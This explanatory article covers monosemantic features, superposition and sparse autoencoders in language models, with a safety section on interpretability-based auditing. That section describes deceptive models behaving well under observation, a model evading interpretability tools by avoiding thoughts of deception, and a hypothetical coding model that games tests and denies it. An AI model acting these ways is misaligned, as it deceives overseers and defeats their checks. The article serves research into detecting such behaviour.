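# Monosemantic features in language models: should each unit have one meaning?

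## Neurons, features and the idea of one meaning per unit

A unit in a neural network is monosemantic if it stands for one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers use both terms in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute and how. A language model has a very large number of units, and nobody assigns them tasks. Training adjusts the connections between them until the model predicts text well, and any meaning a unit has arises during that process. Researchers disagree about whether each unit ends up with one meaning, whether engineers could make that happen, and whether it would be worth the effort.

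### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The models discussed here are transformers, which keep a running vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream at each token position. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its own result to it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the stream as the communication channel between layers. Attention layers move information from one token position to another, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. The MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters, and most of the detection of properties in the text happens in them.

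The neurons sit in the MLP layers. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation on that token, and a neuron with a large activation is said to fire. The neuron then adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A layer's activation vector is the list of all its neurons' activations, so a layer with 512 neurons has one of 512 numbers.

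Much of the argument about single meanings turns on reading such a vector along a direction, and a small invented case shows what that involves. Take a layer of three neurons, and record each activation as its distance above or below that neuron's average, so that negative numbers can occur. Suppose that legal text pushes the layer along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and that recipes push it along (0.8, −0.6, 0). On a token in a contract, the activation vector is (3, 4, 0). To read it along a direction, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products:

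- legal direction: 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 5
- recipe direction: 3 × 0.8 + 4 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0 = 0

On a token in a recipe, the vector is (4, −3, 0), and the readings swap to 0 for law and 5 for cooking. A court judgment about a stolen recipe might produce the sum of the two vectors, (7, 1, 0), which gives a reading of 5 for both.

Now consider the first neuron alone. Its activation is 3 on the contract, 4 on the recipe and 7 on the judgment. Anyone who looked only at that neuron would conclude that it mixes law with cooking, and would be right. Yet the layer as a whole keeps the two perfectly apart, and the two directions recover them. (A single neuron is a direction too: reading along (0, 0, 1) simply returns the activation of the third neuron.)

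### What a feature is

In this example, the features are legal text and recipes. A feature is a property of the input that the network is hypothesised to represent, usually as a direction in the space of activations. No one has a list of a real model's features to check this against, and the field has not agreed on a definition. Gurnee and colleagues take a feature to be an interpretable property of the input that most humans would recognise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three working definitions and write with one in mind, roughly that a feature is a property for which a large enough model would have a dedicated neuron. They also warn against settling on any definition too early.

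A property can meet one of these definitions and not the other. Gurnee and colleagues require that humans can recognize the property, while Elhage and colleagues allow properties that no person has a word for. A unit can look meaningless because the observer lacks the concept. Something close to this happened with InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in this network that fire where a fine-grained pattern lies on one side and a coarse one on the other. Nobody had predicted such a detector, and it confused the researchers at first. In retrospect they found it simple, because a sharp object in front of a blurred background produces this contrast, so the neuron helps to find the object's edge.

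The same network has a neuron that fires for dog heads facing left and for dog heads facing right. Few people would call it polysemantic, because "dog head" covers both. The definition of a polysemantic unit therefore depends on the word "unrelated", and deciding which inputs are unrelated takes judgement. Gurnee and colleagues note that the line between one feature and a composition of related features can be subtle.

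### Three kinds of unit

The claim that each unit has one meaning changes its content with the kind of unit.

If the units are neurons, the claim that each unit has one meaning is about parts that the network plainly has. There are finitely many of them, and researchers can examine them one by one. There is also some reason to hope the claim is true. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons' axes differ from all other directions in the layer. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has none. One could apply an invertible transformation to its coordinates, undo it in the weights that read from the stream, and get a model that behaves identically even though every number in the stream has changed. What the fortieth number in the residual stream represents therefore depends largely on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.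 A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron means, but the neuron may not have one clear meaning.

The claim that each unit has one meaning has to be weaker for directions than for neurons, because a layer has infinitely many directions and most of them will be arbitrary blends. One can reasonably claim that certain directions have one meaning each, and that together they account for most of what the layer does. This is harder to refute than the claim about neurons, since failing to find such directions may only show that the search was poor.

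A third kind of unit, called a latent, belongs to a separate small network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers train an SAE to rebuild a language model's activation vectors from a few active latents out of many, and each latent has its own direction. They hope that a latent corresponds to a feature, but a latent could respond to exactly one concept even if the language model made no use of that concept in that form. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a small language model. They ask whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They leave the question open, although they take the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features have some existence beyond any one model.

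### Mixed neurons, and one explanation of them

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1. It fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to check whether the neuron detects something these pictures share, such as an arrangement of round shapes. This technique adjusts an image until the neuron fires strongly, so whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to all of them.

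Language models have neurons like this as well. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a page from a server) and Korean text, which have no obvious concept in common. A year earlier, Elhage and colleagues had written that neurons in large language models seem rarely to match a clean feature. Gurnee and colleagues tested seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found differences between layers. In the early layers, many neurons responded to large collections of unrelated word sequences. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to have a single subject, such as Python code, though the researchers thought their methods could not yet support conclusive statements about monosemanticity.

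Mixed neurons make it harder to trace how a network reaches its output. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them amounts to 25 connections that no one can consider separately.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why individual neurons respond to a mixture of features. It holds that text has far more properties worth tracking than a layer has neurons, including individual well-known people, programming languages and stock legal phrases, but that very few of them are present on any one token. A network can therefore let features share neurons. Each feature has its own pattern across the neurons, and these patterns overlap slightly, so when one feature is present, a number of others appear to be very faintly present too. Later processing can mostly filter out these faint signals, and serious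 confusion arises only in the rare cases when several overlapping features occur together. On this account, each neuron takes part in the patterns of many features, but each feature is still available as a direction.

One finding in InceptionV1 fits the hypothesis well. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing can't have come from an inability to distinguish cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that the mixing saves neurons, and that later layers can still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

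Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. The invented layer above has three neurons and only two features, yet its first neuron responds to both law and cooking because the features do not line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues call superposition "one potential cause" of polysemanticity. They also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Writers in the field do not always distinguish the two ideas; Gurnee and colleagues state without qualification that polysemanticity is a consequence of superposition. If superposition is the cause, there are more features than neurons, and it makes sense to search for a larger set of overlapping directions. That larger set might not exist if polysemanticity has another cause.

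### Older versions of the question

In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists argued about whether a network should use one unit per concept. The debate was part of connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple, neuron-like units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a representation local when each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

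Their case for the distributed kind was partly one of economy. Imagine that a network has to record the position of a point in some space, and that each unit is active whenever the point falls within that unit's zone. With small zones that do not overlap, one unit covers each distinguishable position, and the code is local. With large overlapping zones, each unit alone is vague about the position, but the combination of active units pins it down. Hinton and colleagues measure accuracy by how many different combinations occur as the point travels a fixed distance. In a space of *k* dimensions, with *n* units whose zones have radius *r*, they show that

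accuracy ∝ *n* × *r*^(*k*−1)

In six dimensions, doubling the radius therefore makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate without adding units. Under the local scheme, accuracy grows only with the *k*th root of the number of units. This advantage, like superposition, depends on the features being sparse. If many points are present at once, each zone contains several of them, and the pattern no longer shows which combination is there.

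Hinton and colleagues granted that local units make it easier for the person who builds a network to know what its parts stand for. They added that this understanding can often be illusory if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of influences among the units. That objection still applies, almost word for word, to current interpretability research.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, described and rejected the "conceptual unit hypothesis", on which a single unit means roughly what a word of natural language means. He proposed instead that the concepts people consciously use are complex patterns of activity over many units, and that each unit participates in many such patterns. On his view, individual units can still have precise meanings. In a model of English past tenses that he discusses, a large pattern over fine-grained units represents the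 verb "go", and one of these units stands for "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", a meaning that only a phonetician would recognise. Smolensky held that a complete and precise account of the system is generally possible only at the level of such units, and that any description in terms of ordinary concepts will be partial or approximate.

Neuroscientists had a parallel dispute about the brain, over the "grandmother cell". Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, traces the name to a comic story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a surgeon removes about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a patient's mother. The patient can still conceive of mothers in general but not of their own, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea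 in 1967, predicting single neurons for faces, hands and places. Gross and his colleagues later found cells in monkeys that fired selectively for hands and for faces. But most face cells also fire, more weakly, for faces other than the one they respond to most, which suggests that a group of cells together identifies an individual.

The idea of a grandmother cell never became precise enough to test properly. Barwich (2019) observes in *The Value of Failure in Science* that it was unclear whether the cell should respond to one particular grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether it should respond to her voice and smell or only to her appearance. Anyone who calls a neuron in a language model monosemantic has to answer similar questions.

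In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, the discoverers of neurons that fire for the actress Jennifer Aniston say that they "unwittingly revived" the debate. They made the recordings in epilepsy patients, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. Such neurons respond to different photographs of her and also to her name, written or spoken. In the review *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) treat these "concept cells" as building blocks of memory. One cell they describe fires for the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both appeared in *Rocky* films, but not for Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. They read this as an association that the patient had learned, but someone who met the same behaviour in a language model might well call the neuron polysemantic. Another group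 has proposed that some of these cells respond to visual similarity, which Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject, partly because the cells respond too late for visual perception.

Monosemanticity means that each neuron represents a single concept. This is easy to confuse with the claim that each concept has a single neuron. Lettvin's story, in which a surgeon removes thousands of mother cells, assumes only the first claim. Similarly, a model could have fifty neurons for Korean text and still be monosemantic throughout.

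Research on language models has produced four positions on what to do about units that mix concepts:

1. Single-meaning features are already present in the network as overlapping directions, and tools such as sparse autoencoders can extract them.
2. Most neurons already have one main job, and they look mixed largely because researchers have described them poorly.
3. Engineers should build and train models whose units have single meanings from the start, instead of trying to untangle finished ones.
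4. Single meaning is the wrong target, because what a network computes need not divide into parts that each carry one human concept.

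## Why single-meaning units would matter for safety

Most researchers who look for single-meaning units, or try to build models from them, want to check a model for danger by interpreting its parts. Their argument starts with how much they would have to check.

### A space too large to search

A layer's activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the volume of that space grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even if each neuron in the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied could only be on or off, the layer would have 2⁵¹², or roughly 10¹⁵⁴, possible states. Bricken and colleagues see no way to understand, search or enumerate this space unless it splits into independent components that people can understand one by one. Such a split would make the task large but manageable. If each neuron had its own fixed meaning, for example, 512 descriptions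 would be enough.

A computer's memory poses the same problem, yet people can work out what a program does without its source code. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), explains that they do this by dividing the memory into variables and finding out what each one stands for. A reader can't understand an instruction such as *y* = *x* + 5 without knowing what *x* and *y* are. Likewise, a weight in a network describes how one activation affects a later one, so nobody can interpret the weight without interpreting both activations. Olah concludes that finding the network's equivalent of variables is arguably the central task.

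Olah once favoured explaining only the states that real inputs produce, which might exclude most of those 10¹⁵⁴ states. He now thinks that even real inputs vary in too many ways for this to work, since an arbitrary object could be entering any photograph from any side.

### From single readings to a complete list

Bricken and colleagues describe what a useful split of a layer into features would look like. Researchers could describe the inputs that activate each feature, and the description would hold up on varied text, including text written to test it. They could also describe each feature's effect on later layers, and the two descriptions would agree. Together, the features would explain a significant portion of what the layer does.

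If a model could be split into units with one meaning each, a developer could monitor it for a particular feature as it runs, or change its behaviour predictably by turning a feature up or down. Researchers could show that the model has learned some property of its data, and test whether it uses that property to produce a given answer. They could also calculate how much a feature contributed to an output, or design inputs that trigger the feature.

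All of these uses deal with only one or a few features at a time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to trust that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and they thought a complete list of its features might help. Olah (2023) explains in *Interpretability Dreams* why ordinary testing isn't enough. Machine learning is usually concerned with average performance over some distribution of inputs, whereas "a model will never lie" is a claim about every input, including inputs unlike any in the tests. Auditors might be able to check every feature, even though they can't check every input.

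A model with broad knowledge of the world has to represent deception, if only to follow a crime novel, so its list of features will include deception. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest trying to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the connected sets of units that carry out particular behaviours. An auditor might find, for instance, that the deception features affect how the model processes stories but not what it tells a user.

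A complete list would also help with dangers that nobody has thought of. In *Interpretability* (2021), Olah divides potential safety failures into known and unknown ones, and wants auditors to be able to catch the unknown ones too. A detector built for a known problem may be enough to catch it, but to find an unknown problem, the auditor has to look at everything and notice what is wrong.

Olah calls the idea of a complete list of features vague and highly speculative. Even a complete list might contain too many features for anyone to read. He hopes the features form families, such as "word X in language Y", so that people could understand them as they would a large but well-organised database.

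### Amodei's case for doing it soon

The best-known argument for urgency is Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, where Bricken, Olah and their colleagues did this research. He holds that many of the risks of AI come from opacity. Developers control how a model is trained but don't design the mechanisms that result, so they can't rule out that training has produced a tendency to deceive people or seek power. The model's behaviour is weak evidence, because a deceptive model would behave well while people watched. Opacity also keeps the dispute about these dangers from being settled. Amodei sympathises both with those who find the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who find them laughable, and he expects that conclusive evidence of danger, if it exists, will most likely come from looking inside models.

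He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan, a check-up that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems, from lying to weaknesses that let users get around the safeguards. He was willing to bet that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable not to understand how such systems work. He therefore described a race between interpretability and the models' intelligence, and reported that Anthropic aimed to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. To improve interpretability's chances, he proposed more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China, which he thought could give the field an extra year or two.

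Amodei compares the scan to a test set, the data that developers hold back from training so they can measure a model fairly. Suppose a developer finds a worrying feature and trains the model until the feature no longer fires. The training might have removed the problem, or it might only have moved it to where the scan can't detect it. Amodei therefore advises great caution about training on the results of interpretability tools, and would limit even how often developers use those results to guide changes in training.

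### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for single-meaning units as a route to safety rests on five premises:

1. The network's state splits into units that an auditor can read one at a time.
2. The auditor can tell what each unit means, and can check the answer.
3. The split is the network's own, and not one of many that would do equally well.
4. The units account for nearly everything the network does.
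5. Dangerous properties show up as units, or combinations of units, that an auditor would recognise.

Reading units one at a time gets around the problem of size. If a unit's meaning depended on which other units were active, the auditor would have to study exponentially many combinations.

To tell what a unit means, an auditor needs evidence about both what activates it and how it affects the model's output. Suppose a unit fires on news reports about bribery. To check the label "bribery", the auditor could test the unit on bribery stories in other languages and on stories about innocent payments, then increase its activation and see whether the model starts to write about bribes.

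Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about the premise that the split is the network's own. An example from *Interpretability Dreams* shows how a reading can be accurate without matching a part of the network. A vision model may have a dog-head detector in one layer and only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) will still find a "dog detector" in the earlier layer, because those features together predict a dog's head very well.

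Proponents of the argument differ on how much the units must cover. Bricken and colleagues require a significant portion of one layer's function, but a complete list would have to include almost everything. Amodei reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the list was at most about 3% complete.

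Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* gives the reason for accepting the last premise. A model that is acting deceptively may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception, so its activations might give it away even if its words do not. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) counters that a deceptive model that knows about interpretability tools could follow a simple policy of not thinking about deception very often.

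### Finding a hidden objective

The number of premises an auditor needs depends on the aim. Hubinger distinguishes best-case transparency, understanding some chosen piece of a model well, from worst-case transparency, being able to tell whether something exists anywhere in the model. An auditor can show that a model has a problem by finding one instance of it, but ruling the problem out requires a claim about the whole network.

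Models that researchers deliberately build with hidden objectives illustrate the difference. In one exercise Amodei describes, a "red team" planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. *AuditBench* (2026) uses models with hidden behaviours to compare auditing techniques.

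Suppose a model that writes software has learned in training the goal of passing its tests by any means, and denies this when asked. An auditor runs it on a few hundred programming tasks and looks for units that are unusually active. One of them fires just before the model writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without doing the calculation. The model goes back to solving the problems when the auditor ablates this unit, and cheats more when the auditor turns it up. The auditor then reads the code, where any programmer can see the trick.

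The auditor needed only one readable unit for this, along with a way to check its meaning and enough programming knowledge to recognize the problem. The other units could all have been unreadable. A different method might have divided the objective among three units, but the auditor could have noticed it from any of them. The units could also have covered only a tenth of what the network does, provided the objective fell within that tenth. Even a slightly wrong label would have done no harm, because anyone can confirm the cheating by reading the code.

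### Ruling one out

Now take a second model, with no known flaw. The company wants assurance that it has no hidden objective before letting it work unsupervised on customers' systems. The auditor goes through every unit on the list and finds nothing suspicious. There is no incriminating code to open this time, so the conclusion depends entirely on the list, and it can fail at each of the five premises:

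- Some units may have no fixed meaning of their own, in which case the objective could sit in a combination of activations that nobody examined.
- Some labels may be wrong. If 99.9% of 30 million labels are right, 30,000 are wrong, and one wrong label could be enough to hide the objective.
- Another split, just as good, might contain a clear unit for cheating on tests where the auditor's split has forty units that look like ordinary programming knowledge.
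- The objective may lie in what the units leave out. If it affects the model's behaviour only on rare occasions, it will hardly show in an average measure of how much the units explain.
- Every unit may be harmless and correctly labelled while the danger lies in how several of them interact, a possibility that Hubinger points out.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asks how anyone would know they hadn't missed the deceptive circuit, and whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough. One reader proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and switch off the rest. This would turn the gap in coverage from a safety problem into a small loss of ability. The objection in the same discussion was that researchers might not fully understand even that part, since SAE latents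 can mean something slightly different from their labels, and their exact values can carry information that the labels leave out.

Companies have begun to consider what a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting, would look like. Roger Grosse sketched three for Anthropic, one based on interpretability, and stated that none fully succeeds (*Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*). The interpretability sketch relies on "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these fired more than a handful of times in use, the company would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

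Goldowsky-Dill asked in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* how anyone would find such features. By definition they hardly ever fire in ordinary use, and feature-extraction methods generally learn only features that occur in the data. Researchers would have to trigger them, for example by feeding the model transcripts of harmful behaviour, and hope that the same features fire when the model misbehaves on its own. A proponent of the sketch agreed that this is an open problem and suggested that the warning sign might be that the feature for harmful intent is active while the features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are not.

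Anthropic aims to detect most problems, a goal between finding one problem and ruling all of them out. A company could estimate its success rate by planting flaws in models and counting how many the auditors catch, without claiming to have read every unit. The estimate would be reliable only to the extent that the planted flaws resemble real ones. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers can make realistic models with poisoned training data, but would find it difficult to make a realistic model of scheming.

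## First view: single-meaning features are hidden in the network and can be extracted

The first view holds that a trained language model already contains the single-meaning units an auditor needs, stored as overlapping directions in activation space, and that these units can be extracted. The evidence that models store features this way comes mainly from networks small enough to check by hand.

### Three features in two dimensions

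Nobody knows a language model's features in advance, so Elhage and colleagues invented data whose features they did know. The input *x* is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. A small network squeezes this list into a shorter list *h*, then tries to rebuild the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The two steps combine into one formula, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), where each column of *W* is one feature's direction. The first step, *Wx*, adds up the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its value. The second step reads the sum along every direction, as in the earlier example of legal text and recipes, then adds a constant and turns negative results into zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to bring *x*′ as close to *x* as possible, with errors on important features counting for more.

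Suppose there are three equally important features, A, B and C, and only two numbers to store them in. The best arrangement that uses all three is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between any two directions:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading any of these directions along another gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. With *b* set to zero, the network handles different inputs as follows:

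| Features present, each with value 1 | The two stored numbers | Readings along A, B and C | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone comes back exactly, because the false readings on the other two directions are negative and the ReLU removes them. When two features with value 1 occur together, each reduces the other by half, so both come back as 0.5. If all three occur with value 1, they cancel completely, and the output is the same as for an empty input. If A has the value 1 and B only 0.4, A comes back as 0.8 and B as 0.

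Now treat the two stored numbers as the activations of two neurons. The first neuron is at 1 when A is present and at −0.5 when either B or C is. The second ignores A, but goes up to 0.87 for B and down to −0.87 for C. Both are polysemantic. Choosing different axes would not help, since the three directions add up to zero. Along any axis, the readings for A, B and C must therefore also add up to zero, so an axis that responds to one feature has to respond to at least one other. Yet each of the three directions has a single meaning once the ReLU has removed the negative readings. (Strictly, the toy network applies no nonlinear function to its two stored numbers, which makes them more like coordinates of the residual stream than like MLP neurons.)

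### Why rare features can share space

The triangle fails only when features coincide, so its value depends on how often they do. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that two or more are active is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If each is active half the time, the chance is 3 × 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 50%.

The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and give up on C, always guessing its average value. The two strategies can be compared by their average squared error, assuming for simplicity that an active feature always has the value 1:

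| How often each feature is active | Two or more active | Error with three shared directions | Error with A and B stored, C guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |

With rare features, sharing reduces the error about twelvefold. With common ones, it more than doubles the error.

The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained behaved in the same way. On dense data, where features are active most of the time, they stored as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the networks began to store extra ones at overlapping angles, starting with the less important features. The ReLU was essential because, without it, A alone would come back as 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the false readings would add to the error every time. A purely linear network never benefits from representing more features than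 it has dimensions.

Larger sets of features produced other regular shapes. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, formed a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each gives a false reading of about +0.31 on the next, which a ReLU alone does not remove because it is positive. Training made *b* slightly negative, which cuts off small readings, and lengthened the directions to compensate.

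These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition in networks whose features are known, but they are weak evidence about language models. Elhage and colleagues chose data with sparse features because they believed real features are sparse, and they suspected that the neat geometry was at least partly specific to the toy networks. They hypothesized that a real network noisily simulates a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

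### Working backwards from the activations

In the toy network, anyone can look up the directions in *W*. In a language model, researchers see only the stored activation vectors. They don't know the directions, how many there are, or which of them are present on a given token. Mathematicians call the task of finding them dictionary learning. The aim is to write every activation vector, now called *x*, as approximately

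*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where the *d*s are a fixed set of directions (the dictionary), the *f*s say how strongly each is present, and nearly all of the *f*s are zero on any one token.

If the model stores more features than it has dimensions, the dictionary also needs more directions than dimensions. The same vector can then be explained in more than one way. Even if we know the three directions A, B and C, we can rebuild the vector (1, 0) exactly from 1 unit of A, from 1.5 units of A with half a unit each of B and C, or from infinitely many other combinations. Sparsity favors the explanation with the fewest active directions, which here is A alone, the correct one.

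Finding the sparsest explanation is computationally intractable in general, but good approximate methods exist. Bricken and colleagues tried several and settled on a weak one, the sparse autoencoder. They chose it partly because it can handle billions of activation vectors, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might find things in the activations that the model cannot use.

The triangle shows how that could happen. When A and B are both present, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87). A thorough search would correctly find that the sparsest explanation is 1 unit of A and 1 of B. But the network's own readout recovers only 0.5 of each, so the search would overstate the information available to the network in one step. An SAE reads out features much as an MLP layer does, so it should have roughly the same limits.

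### The sparse autoencoder step by step

Training an SAE takes five steps:

1. Run the language model over a large amount of text and save its activation vectors from one place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer.
2. Pass each vector *x* through an encoder, which computes one number per latent: *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *b*ₑ). Each latent reads the vector along its own direction, and the constant *b*ₑ determines how strong the reading must be before the latent becomes active.
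3. Pass the latents through a decoder. It multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's output direction *d*, adds the results, and adds back the constant *b*. This gives the rebuilt vector *x̂*.
4. Compute the loss, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …). The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty on the total activation of the latents.
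5. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeat over millions or billions of vectors.

A higher λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The output directions must have a fixed length, or training could reduce the penalty just by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

This procedure uses no information about meaning, or about what the language model later does with its activations. Each latent initially has only a number, and researchers label it afterwards by looking at the text on which it is active. So if a latent that is active on French text also turns out to make the model write French, that is independent evidence for the label.

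The penalty is meant to select a few latents, but it also shrinks their activations. Suppose A is present with strength 1 and its latent has activation *f*. The loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the latent's activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

Later designs avoid this. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a TopK SAE on OpenAI's models. It keeps only the *k* most active latents on each token and needs no penalty. The JumpReLU SAE, described by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold and leaves activations above it unchanged. It penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations. A separate problem is that large dictionaries tend to break a general concept into special cases. To address this, Bussmann,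 Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. Each dictionary must rebuild the activations on its own, so the small ones have to learn general concepts.

### A layer with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues ran the first detailed test of the method on a language model, using their one-layer transformer, the simplest model that researchers could not otherwise understand. They saved 8 billion activation vectors from its single MLP layer and trained SAEs of many sizes on them, from 512 to 131,072 latents. They focused on one with 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron.

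One latent fires on Arabic script, which Arabic, Persian and Urdu share. This is easy to test because a computer can recognise the script's characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises with the latent's activation, from 25% when it is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

The latent also misses the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), on which a different Arabic latent fires instead. Over 40 million tokens, its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the automated test for Arabic script (1 would be a perfect match).

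The latent's effects also fit its label. When the researchers ablated it, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, and when they fixed latents such as this one at a high value, the model produced text that matched the latents' labels. Searching the neurons would not have revealed a similar unit. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic script among its 20 most activating examples, and only in one example. The neuron whose activity most resembled the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

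Another latent fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The neuron most like it also fires on program code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. But the latent's correlation with a computer test for base64 was only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to the test, which also accepts hexadecimal strings. Hexadecimal is another way of writing data, and the SAE has a separate latent for it. The test for a DNA latent was too strict and rejected sequences with spaces in them.

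Both times, the researchers concluded that the error was in their test rather than the latent. They are probably correct, since anyone can read the examples. But these features had a fixed alphabet and were chosen because they are easy to test. Most latents stand for things like text about fantasy games, for which no such test exists, so their labels depend entirely on someone's reading of the examples.

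To find out whether the typical latent is as clear as these, one author rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Many neurons seem to have one meaning on the inputs that activate them most but turn out to have several at lower activations, so the researchers divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and had each rated separately. The score, out of 14, reflected how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the unit's effect on the output.

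The rater scored 412 activation intervals from 162 units. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it represented. The median interval of a latent scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. High-activation intervals fitted the explanations better than low-activation ones, perhaps because a latent's direction differs slightly from that of the feature it is meant to capture.

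One rater who is also an author is weak evidence, even with blinding, but automated tests supported the same conclusion. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each unit and then used it to predict the unit's activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the description to judge whether the unit makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The 74% score also means that the descriptions of latents left out a good deal.

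Bricken and colleagues tested whether latents have clear meanings only because text does. Activations carry over patterns from the text, so an SAE could find those patterns even in a model that has learned nothing. The researchers shuffled the numbers in each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broader contexts, and the researchers could not interpret them. So the structure in the original latents comes at least partly from the model's training.

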